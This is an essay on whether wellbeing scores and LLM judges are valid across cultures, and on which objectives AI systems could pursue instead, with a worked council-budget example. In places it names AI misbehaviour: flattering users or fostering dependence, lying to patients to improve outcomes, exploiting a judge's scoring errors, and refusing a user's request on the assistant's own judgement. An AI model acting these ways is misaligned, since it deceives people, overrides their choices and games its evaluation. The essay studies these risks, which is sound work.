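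The models also predicted too little difference between countries. After the researchers adjusted for people's circumstances, average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level, and LLaMA's stayed within 0.2. The models underestimated satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and overestimated it in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Three of them made their largest errors for Ethiopia, and Gemma made its largest for Mexico.

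Good predictions of individuals' answers vary less than the answers themselves. If a profile accounts for a third of the variance in people's answers, the best possible predictions will have a standard deviation 58% as large as that of the answers. This can explain why the models' predictions vary too little between individuals, but it can't explain errors in country averages, because good predictions based on people's countries should get those averages about right.

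Some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the survey. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that the differences between countries are genuine because they recur in repeated surveys, but a national habit of choosing high numbers would recur too. The models also predicted a larger effect of education on satisfaction than the survey shows, and rounding by less educated people could hide part of that effect in the survey. Still, the models' task was to predict the answers people gave, so we can't credit them with correcting those answers.

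The researchers then tested whether more information would help. They told Claude that people in sub-Saharan Africa usually report lower satisfaction than people elsewhere, and had it make new predictions for 14,000 people in 14 countries. Its predictions for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe fell and became more accurate, though part of the gap remained. Its predictions also changed for Latin America and other places the researchers hadn't mentioned. A developer who corrects a judge for one country would therefore have to recheck it for all the others.

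Newer models have improved in some ways. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. The older models had understated the difference that income makes, while the newer ones slightly overstated it. The newer models' predictions also varied more for poor people than for rich people, as people's own answers do. But within income groups, their predictions still varied 24% to 60% less than people's answers. The study didn't examine errors in each country's average, so it doesn't show whether newer models still overestimate Ethiopians' satisfaction and underestimate Mexicans'.

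Powdthavee left Iraq out of the main comparison of countries because many Iraqis' satisfaction answers were nearly identical to their answers about income. That looks like a fault in the data, so a model's failure to predict those answers may not be a flaw in the model.

### How model judges compare with local people

Most studies of model judges compare their judgments with local people's on whether a story, picture or piece of advice suits a culture. Judging cultural fit is only part of judging whether something would help a person there, but a model that does the first badly is unlikely to do the rest well.

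In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) used AI to create illustrated stories about living with diabetes for five African communities. Nineteen people from those communities and five AI models scored the stories from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted local life. In the table, agreement among raters would be 1 if they all gave identical scores.

| Community | Agreement among local raters | Correlation of judges with raters |
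|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Kikuyu | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Xichangana | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |

The AmaXhosa raters agreed with each other about as much as the Luo raters did, so careless rating doesn't explain why the judges did much worse on the AmaXhosa ratings.

The judges' average scores also differed from those of local raters. Xichangana raters in Mozambique gave their stories 24.5 on average, while the judges gave them between 60 and 69. The raters objected, for example, to a hat worn in a hospital, which is disrespectful there, and to fluent Portuguese that sounded Brazilian. For Kikuyu stories, GPT-5.5 and Kimi scored 14 to 16 points lower than local people. A company that relied on either judge to compare the two communities would get the difference between them wrong by about 50 points or more.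 There were only about four raters per community, so a few unusually strict or generous people could explain part of this error, but probably not most of it.

Language model judges tend to miss mistaken cultural associations more than factual errors. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in AI-written stories, ideas and how-to advice. No model judge caught more than 48% of these errors. In one of them, a story treated jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where it reminds readers of funerals. The model judges improved when the researchers gave them descriptions and examples of such errors.

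*CURE* (2025) is more encouraging. Its model judge's scores for 400 answers correlated with human ratings at .72 to .81. But the same three trained people rated every answer, so they almost certainly rated answers about cultures other than their own. In about a third of the cases where the judge and the raters strongly disagreed, the judge had missed unstated cultural priorities.

Comparing advice with a national survey doesn't remove the need for local raters. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scores advice for individualism and subtracts the country's average attitude. On a question about women's careers after marriage, India's average is 2.08 on a scale from 1 to 5, so an answer that scores 3.9 would count as 1.8 points too individualistic. Two language models produce the advice scores, so those scores need checking too. Even if the 1.8-point gap is correct, it doesn't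 show that the advice was bad for the woman who asked for it.

### Local languages and cultural personas

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, tried to fix a judge by prompting it in the local language and by telling it to answer as a local person. Five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, answered questions about 626 pictures of food, clothes and buildings on a scale from 1 to 5. One question was whether convenience-store food looks good, and Chinese people are more likely than Americans to think it does. Raters within each group largely agreed, but the two groups' ratings were slightly negatively correlated.

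Prompting six model judges in Chinese instead of English barely changed their ratings. Giving them a persona had a larger effect, but not enough to match the human ratings. When the Americans rated a picture 1 or 2, the judges did so only 10% to 24% of the time, and even the most effective American persona raised this to no more than 27%. Showing the judges five examples of human ratings increased the number of 5s they gave, but not the number of 1s and 2s.

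Language can matter more in other settings. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested four judges in 27 languages on tasks such as translation and summaries. Writing the prompt in the language of the text raised some judges' scores and lowered others' for the same text, and averaging the scores across judges hid this difference.

### The judge has a scale too

A judge that avoids low numbers has a response style, and so do models that answer questionnaires about themselves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes three models that agreed with both personality statements and their opposites, a bias of up to 1.5 points. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), models scored higher in Arabic than in English on questions about God's love, by 20% of the maximum. Models may rate other people differently from how they rate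 themselves, but these results give no reason to assume that the models' scales stay fixed.

A model judge therefore needs its own test of measurement invariance. For each group, write

judge's score = *c* + *d* × local people's score + error

The judge's scores are comparable across groups only if *c* and *d* are the same in every group. In the African study, *c* seems to have been far too high for the Xichangana stories.

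If the judge predicts people's ratings of their own lives, its errors add to theirs. When those ratings follow *a* + *bW*, where *W* is wellbeing, the judge's average score is

*c* + *d*(*a* + *bW*) = (*c* + *da*) + *dbW*

Suppose people's answers rise by 0.7 points for each unit of wellbeing, and the judge's predictions rise by 0.5 for each point in their answers. A one-unit increase in wellbeing then raises the judge's prediction by only 0.35.

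### How to test a judge

Suppose a company wants to use the same language model as a judge in Kenya and Germany. It could write 200 conversations about situations that occur in both countries, such as losing a job or quarrelling with a parent, and have local writers adapt the details. Each conversation would need several possible replies. These could follow the design of *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025), in which people from different countries chose among five replies with the same content but different styles.

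The conversations have to match, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the conversations instead of the judge. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) uses this reasoning to test a judge in related languages, but acknowledges that the model generating the conversations may write better in some languages than others. Having local writers produce the conversations would reduce that problem.

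Local people then rate how well each reply would serve the person, without seeing the judge's scores. The company needs quite a few raters because some are stricter than others. If their strictness has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four raters will typically be off by 5 points, however many conversations they rate, while the average of 25 will typically be off by 2. The raters should also differ in age, sex, class and religion, or the judge may match the views of only one group of Kenyans.

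Raters have their own response styles, so if a judge gives higher scores than Kenyan raters do, the judge may be generous or the raters may be strict. People who have lived in both countries could help separate these explanations by rating both sets of conversations. Raters could also choose the better of two replies instead of scoring them, though this tests only whether the judge ranks replies correctly within a country.

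The results might look like this:

| | Kenya | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from local raters | 50 | 50 |
| Average score from the judge | 62 | 48 |
| Rise in the judge's score when the local score rises by 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Pairs in which the judge and local people prefer the same reply | 64% | 85% |

When local people rate a reply as excellent (80), this judge gives it about the same score in both countries (74 and 75). When they rate a reply as terrible (20), the judge gives it 50 in Kenya and 21 in Germany. The company would therefore notice bad replies to Germans but miss those to Kenyans. A single figure for agreement with humans would not show this difference, so Lee and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each group of raters separately.

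*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds that fluency and cultural competence can be independent, so a judge that handles Swahili grammar well may still misjudge advice to a Kenyan. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the judge. The test should also include replies from a system trained to score highly with the judge, since those are most likely to exploit its mistakes.

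If the judge fails, it can still be used for some purposes alongside human ratings. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains how researchers can combine simulated answers with a human sample and adjust for the difference. For example, if the judge averages 65 over 100,000 Kenyan conversations, and scores a random sample of them 12 points higher on average than local people do, the corrected average is 53. That average can be used to report how Kenyan users are doing, but the correction doesn't fix individual conversations' scores, so it wouldn't make the judge safe to use as a training reward.

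### Why five judges may be no better than one

Hilliard and colleagues cite research in which a diverse panel of judges reduced bias. A panel helps when its members make different mistakes. If each of *n* judges has errors with a standard deviation of *s*, and any two judges' errors correlate at *r*, the panel's average has errors with a standard deviation of

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If *s* is 20 points and the judges' errors are uncorrelated, averaging five judges reduces the typical error to 8.9 points. If their errors correlate at .8, averaging five judges reduces it only to 18.3 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 17.9.

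Models that learned from much of the same text are likely to share errors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues blame part of the models' poor performance on training text that comes mostly from rich, English-speaking and well-connected countries. If that text contains little about life in southern Mozambique, a second model trained on it can't supply what the first one lacked. All five judges overrated the Xichangana stories, by 35 to 45 points. In Lee and colleagues' study, both the American and the Chinese models came closer to the Chinese raters on Chinese pictures. Shared text may not be the only reason, since all six models avoided low scores and the Chinese raters gave higher scores to the pictures on which the groups disagreed.

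High agreement can also mean little when one answer is much more common than the others, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). Two judges who each label 95% of replies "safe" at random will agree about 90% of the time. The same study found particularly weak agreement between judges on cultural sensitivity.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because when two judges give the same reply very different scores, at least one must be wrong. A company could send those replies to local raters first. But it would also have to send some replies on which the judges agree, to find mistakes like the one all five judges made about the Xichangana stories.

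## What objectives remain if no single score is valid everywhere?

Neither surveys nor language model judges provide a wellbeing score that an AI could safely maximise in every culture. People still have to decide what AI systems should aim for, and at least five options require less of a wellbeing measure. An invented case will help test them.

A district council has €1 million a year for community services and uses an AI to help divide it. The district has a fishing town of 8,000 people, who want a counselling service, and a mountain valley of 2,000 people, who speak another language and want help caring for their elderly at home. Average wellbeing is 6 in the town and 5 in the valley. Suppose for now that the council knows these true levels, and that money works equally well in both places:

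gain in wellbeing = √(euros spent per person) / 10

Spending €100 per person then raises wellbeing by 1 point, and it takes €400 to raise it by 2.

### Minimum levels instead of one total

The council could track health, relationships, money and so on separately, and require each to stay above a minimum. The approval rules for Return on Flourishing work partly in this way. Ruan and colleagues say that an organisation should ordinarily approve or expand an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

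1. The system's overall return on flourishing is positive, compared with what would have happened without it.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
3. No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds under other weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about what caused the change.
5. The system does at least as well as feasible alternative designs.

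In one example, AI raises a company's output by 15%, cuts errors by 12% and makes money, but the workers lose autonomy, financial security and contact with their team. An ordinary business case would count this as a success. Under the five rules, the company would have to change the design before expanding it, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through better pay.

For minimum standards of wellbeing to work across cultures, each minimum has to mean the same thing in every group, but people don't have to agree on how much friendship makes up for lost health. For example, a monk and a stockbroker who disagree about the value of money can both object to a system that makes them ill.

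Rules 1 and 5 reintroduce a total score, though. If one design is better for health and another for relationships, someone needs weights to decide which does "at least as well". The rules could instead require a design to be better on every dimension, but then hardly any would pass. Many separate checks also produce false alarms. With six dimensions and five groups there are 30 checks, and if each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach, a harmless system has a 79% chance of failing at least one.

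In the district, bringing everyone up to a minimum of 6.5 would cost €200,000 in the town and €450,000 in the valley, but the council would still need another way to decide how to spend the remaining €350,000. Bringing everyone up to 7 would cost €1.6 million, which is more than the budget, so the council would have to choose who stays below the minimum.

Minimums are also weaker when a system is optimising against them. If an AI maximised profit subject to a minimum of 5 for workers' autonomy, nothing in its objective would stop autonomy falling from 8 to 5. Ruan and colleagues want people to use their rules as a decision aid, with thresholds and weights that the deploying company doesn't set alone.

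### A shared core with local weights

Communities could instead share a short list of indicators, add their own, and choose their own weights. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest values that recur across many cultures and might form the shared list: physical and psychological safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life, and belonging to a moral community. The valley might add the survival of its language, and the town might add safety at sea.

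Then only the core has to be comparable between communities. This works well when a community uses the score for its own decisions. For example, the valley can use its score to decide whether to spend its money on home visits or a minibus, and nobody in the town has to agree with the valley's weights.

Letting each community set its own weights works badly when communities compete for the same money. Suppose home visits would raise the valley's relationships score by 2 points and its finances score by 0.5. With equal weights, the project scores 1.25 and loses to a project in the town that scores 1.5. If the valley announces that relationships count for 0.8 and finances for 0.2, its project scores 1.7 and wins, although it does as much good as before. The valley may be sincere, but the council can't tell, and next year the town will have a reason to revise its weights too.

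### Progress against one's own past

A developer could also ask whether each community is doing better than it used to, which avoids comparing communities with each other. Differences in where groups start on the scale then cancel out, as long as people keep using the scale in the same way.

National habits in answering questions about feelings seem fairly stable. Sortheix and Weber compared the 2006 and 2012 rounds of the European Social Survey and found that the intercepts stayed the same in 16 of 21 countries for positive feelings and in 18 of 22 for negative ones. Each round surveyed different people, so the result doesn't show that individuals are equally consistent. Benjamin and colleagues' American data suggest that they aren't.

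Even with a stable scale, a person's own past can be a poor standard for judging how much an assistant has helped. A woman who has just left a violent husband will probably be doing better in a year, whatever her assistant does. An 85-year-old man may be doing slightly worse, even if his assistant has helped him a great deal. Comparing each of them with similar people who don't have the assistant would address this problem, but it wouldn't tell a developer which of the two to put more effort into helping.

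Comparing progress in percentages brings back the problem that subtraction removed. A rise from 4 to 5 is 25%. If people in another group give answers 2 points higher for the same lives, the same improvement takes them from 6 to 7, which is about 17%.

### Preventing severe suffering

People who disagree about the ideal family may still agree that nobody should starve or live in agony. Laukkonen and colleagues say that harm prevention has clearer criteria for success, and that reducing pain appeals to people partly because pain is immediate and universal. If they are right, an AI could concentrate on reducing severe suffering and leave people to pursue the good life in their own ways.

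Measures of distress, however, don't seem much more comparable than measures of satisfaction. In *A cross-sectional study examining the reliability and invariance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress with 12,059 university students in ten countries and regions. The loadings matched but the intercepts didn't, which is also the usual result for life satisfaction. *Country Indicators Moderating the Relationship Between Phubbing and Psychological Distress* reports the same for a different distress scale in 20 countries. In the European data, Sortheix and Weber had to let a little over a fifth of the intercepts vary, for both negative and positive feelings.

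The PHQ-9, a nine-question measure of depression symptoms, has done better. In *Psychometric properties of the Armenian and Georgian versions of the PHQ-9*, its intercepts matched in the two countries, while an anxiety scale and a wellbeing scale failed even the test of equal loadings. Both scales failed narrowly and would have passed under the looser limit used in the 65-nation study of life satisfaction. *Measurement invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* found that the depression and anxiety scales were both largely comparable across Britain, Ireland, Spain and Italy. But these comparisons are between neighbours, so they don't show how the PHQ-9 would do in Ghana and Japan.

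Chen and colleagues also excluded students with a diagnosed mental disorder. This is common in questionnaire research, but it removes many of the people an AI focused on suffering would most need to find.

An AI that only has to identify people in serious trouble may not need to measure exact levels of wellbeing. *Trusting in times of the COVID-19 crisis* cites a large meta-analysis in which the usual PHQ-9 cut-off, 10 out of 27, did not differ significantly in accuracy between more and less developed countries. It also reports that the cut-off catches about 85% of people with depression and wrongly flags about 11% of people without it. If 100 people in a town of 1,000 are depressed, the cut-off would flag about 85 of them and about 99 people who aren't.

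Questions about hunger are more promising because they ask what has happened to people. The Food Insecurity Experience Scale has eight, ranging from worrying about food to going without it for a whole day. The United Nations describes such experiences as "fairly common across cultures". The scale uses a Rasch model, in which

probability of answering yes = 1 / (1 + e^(*q* − *p*))

Here *p* is how severe a person's food insecurity is, and *q* is how severe the experience in the question is. If the two are equal, the person has a 50% chance of saying yes. *Food security measurement in a global context* explains how researchers made survey results from 153 countries and territories comparable. They estimated *q* for every question in each country, put the estimates in common units, and took the median for each question as the global standard. Researchers can then convert a country's results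 to that standard.

The conversion doesn't always work. In *Dietary Patterns, Food Insecurity, and Their Relationships with Food Sources*, it worked for St Vincent and the Grenadines but not for Fiji, so the researchers couldn't compare the two countries. The conversion would also miss a country where shame made people deny every kind of hardship equally. Still, people are less likely to be vague about whether they ate yesterday than about whether their life is a 5 or a 7.

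Comparing one kind of suffering with another is harder. Suppose the council can treat either depression in the town or constant pain in the valley. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the healthy life people lose to illness and injury, compares conditions by giving each a weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). Its report for 2015, *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and years lived with disability*, found no systematic differences in these weights between populations, based on surveys from nine countries.

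Later and more local studies found less agreement. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* used answers from 37,318 people and found a high overall correlation with the global weights, but the weights for about a quarter of the conditions differed by more than a factor of two. In *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, people in a poor South African community gave ear pain a weight of 0.486, compared with 0.013 globally. Part of that gap must be noise, since they also ranked blindness as less severe than moderate vision loss. But they gave untreated injuries especially high weights, and a broken arm is worse for someone who does manual work for a living and can't get to a clinic.

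A target that counts only suffering also leaves out most of what people ask an assistant for, from learning the piano to choosing a school. An AI that optimises for it can do serious harm. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering would have a reason to kill everyone painlessly. Preventing severe suffering makes much more sense as a priority or a limit than as the whole objective.

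### Goals that people set for themselves

*Positive Alignment*, a May 2026 paper by Laukkonen and colleagues, would let people choose the goals. It compares AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which focused on illness and learned less about what makes a life go well. An AI system can obey every prohibition and still flatter people or make them dependent on it, so the paper calls for developers to support flourishing as well as prevent harm. Some of the authors work for AI companies, but the paper presents their own views, not their employers'.

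They don't want developers to decide what flourishing is. A good life depends on local knowledge and personal trade-offs that no central body has, so they expect any central definition to end in paternalism or authoritarianism. Writing flourishing into a fixed reward would also be like trying to write a contract that covers every possible future. And a system trained on a single stand-in for flourishing, such as happiness or productivity, might distort the lives it is meant to improve, because good lives can include struggle, moral conflict and even suffering. They therefore warn against treating wellbeing as "a single objective to maximize".

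On their view, a person can still authorise an assistant to refuse something they want in the moment. Mateus, who is trying to stop gambling, might tell his assistant in the morning to refuse if he asks for a betting site at night. The refusal will annoy him, but he made that decision himself. If the assistant refused because it had decided by itself that he gambles too much, it would be taking the decision away from him, even if it was right.

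Communities could likewise add their own "wrapper" of rules to a general model, and a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Independent auditors would check whether a wrapper does what it promises, and people could copy and change it, or leave. Laukkonen and colleagues call this polycentric governance, meaning that many overlapping bodies share oversight.

Small parts of this already exist. The Collective Intelligence Project, working with Anthropic, had about 1,000 people help write principles for a model, and the resulting model showed less social bias without doing worse on benchmarks. OpenAI consulted more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed some of its rules, but it made the final decisions itself and rejected proposals on erotica and custom political content as too risky. These trials show that the public can influence a model, but not that anyone's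 life went better as a result.

Laukkonen and colleagues note that autonomy, happiness and duty mean different things in different societies, so a worldwide system built on one doctrine would spread one culture's values. But some traditions put collective stability or religious and political authority above even the core values the paper suggests. The researchers therefore favour values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism. They accept that this is a moral choice rather than a neutral one, and that some people will find any such system harmful.

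Their proposal draws on a wider field called pluralistic alignment, which tries to build systems for people with different values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training on average preferences erases legitimate differences between groups, even though people often describe it as democratic. In 2024, Sorensen and co-workers distinguished three alternatives. Suppose a widow asks whether she should move in with her son:

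- Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out the range of reasonable answers.
- Under steerable pluralism, it answers from a perspective that she chooses, such as that of her religion.
- Under distributional pluralism, its answers match the population's. If 70% of people would say yes, so does the model 70% of the time.

The widow would probably benefit most from one of the first two, since a random draw from her neighbours' opinions would be of little use to her. All three are possible because another widow can get a different answer.

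### When people want something harmful

Giving people what they choose isn't always good for them. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that people say they want accurate and honest AI but tend to reward agreement when they rate its answers. They also think that even sincere, locally accepted preferences can damage whole societies. They would have AI pursue competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Local values could guide everything inside those limits.

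Kazeev and Phan also see a danger in judging AI by results. Inflated confidence in a treatment can make patients more likely to stick to it, so a system that maximised outcomes would learn to lie to people for their own good. Under the other options, an AI could also lie to keep someone above a minimum or to reduce their distress. They therefore make honesty a limit that no benefit can outweigh. This still lets a doctor choose when and how to give bad news, as long as the doctor doesn't invent good news instead.

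Kazeev and Phan's limits are harder to defend where local institutions are bad. They would forbid AI to help with bribes, even where bribery is normal. If everyone's assistant refused, corruption might fall, but a mother whose child won't be treated tonight unless she pays the nurse has good reason to want help. A lawfulness requirement also doesn't protect people whom the law mistreats. Kazeev and Phan reply that they don't require AI to carry out every lawful request, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem.

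Letting communities set the goals creates a similar difficulty for minorities within them. Suppose the valley's elders write its wrapper, which tells the assistant to encourage daughters to look after their parents at home. A 17-year-old girl asks it for help applying to a nursing college in the town. The assistant cannot both help her and follow the elders' rules. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on the freedom to leave, which works well for an adult who can switch assistants in a minute. But the girl may lose her home if she leaves, and a younger child may not know that her parents chose the wrapper.

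Some protections probably have to hold whatever a community wants, such as truthful information about colleges and help for someone in danger. Whoever sets them is imposing a standard on the elders. That seems justified here, but paternalists also say their standards are justified. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what they have ruled out, who decided it, and whether the limits suppress some populations more than others. This wouldn't satisfy the elders, but they would know who set the limits they object to.

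### Dividing the million

The town and the valley can each have an assistant with its own values, but the council must divide the €1 million between them. The table shows how it would do so under four rules.

| Rule | Town | Valley |
|---|---|---|
| Raise total wellbeing as much as possible | €800,000 | €200,000 |
| Give each community the same | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Raise the worse-off community as far as possible | €411,000 | €589,000 |
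| Raise the total survey score, if valley answers rise only 0.7 points per unit of wellbeing | €891,000 | €109,000 |

Choosing any of these rules means deciding how much the valley's people count. The council could at least defend the first three in public. Under the last, the valley loses nearly half of what it would get under the first because of how its people answer surveys, and the council may not notice.

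Researchers have methods for combining different groups' values, but someone still has to decide how to weigh total benefit against equality. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) describes a method that sets this balance with an adjustable number, *p*. At *p* = 1 the method favours the greatest total benefit, and as *p* grows towards infinity it favours equality.

Changing the procedure would not let the council avoid the choice. If everyone votes for their own community, the town wins every time. A lottery needs odds, and choosing between 50:50 and 80:20 raises the same question. A rule that both sides must agree gives more power to the side that is harmed less by waiting. Two AI agents could negotiate, one for each community, but *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) found that when agents divided resources, the ethical framework an agent had been given heavily influenced who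 got what. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest arbitration to find agreements that benefit everyone. That could help if the town and the valley can share a nurse, but it can't increase the budget.

A developer who trains one model for everyone also chooses how to weigh their preferences, often without knowing it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites research showing that ordinary training on human preferences implicitly follows a Borda rule, which gives an option one point each time a person ranks another option below it. Suppose 60 raters prefer blunt advice to tactful advice and tactful advice to flattery, while 40 prefer tact to flattery and flattery to bluntness. Tact gets 140 points, bluntness 120 and flattery 40, so the model learns to be tactful. If the raters had never seen the flattering answers, bluntness would have won by 60 to 40. Tact may be a fine outcome, but it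 depended on which answers the developer happened to show people.

The five options are still useful despite this objection, because they can shrink the part of the budget that depends on contested weights. Each of the first three rules gives the town at least €411,000 and the valley at least €200,000. The council could guarantee those amounts and argue only about the remaining €389,000. This is a version of Ruan and colleagues' fourth condition, that a result should hold under different weights. It works as long as people can agree on which rules are reasonable to include.

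People should probably argue about the rest openly. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) holds that real conflicts of value should be visible when people deliberate, even if no fact could settle them. The valley's residents can challenge a weight of one half only if it is stated, rather than hidden in a survey scale or a training method.

The council can also test for weights already built into the AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) tests models by having them rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in decisions such as how to allocate a budget, without indicating who should come first. A council could run a similar test with invented towns and valleys, swapping their languages and customs but not their needs, to see whether the AI's recommended split changes.
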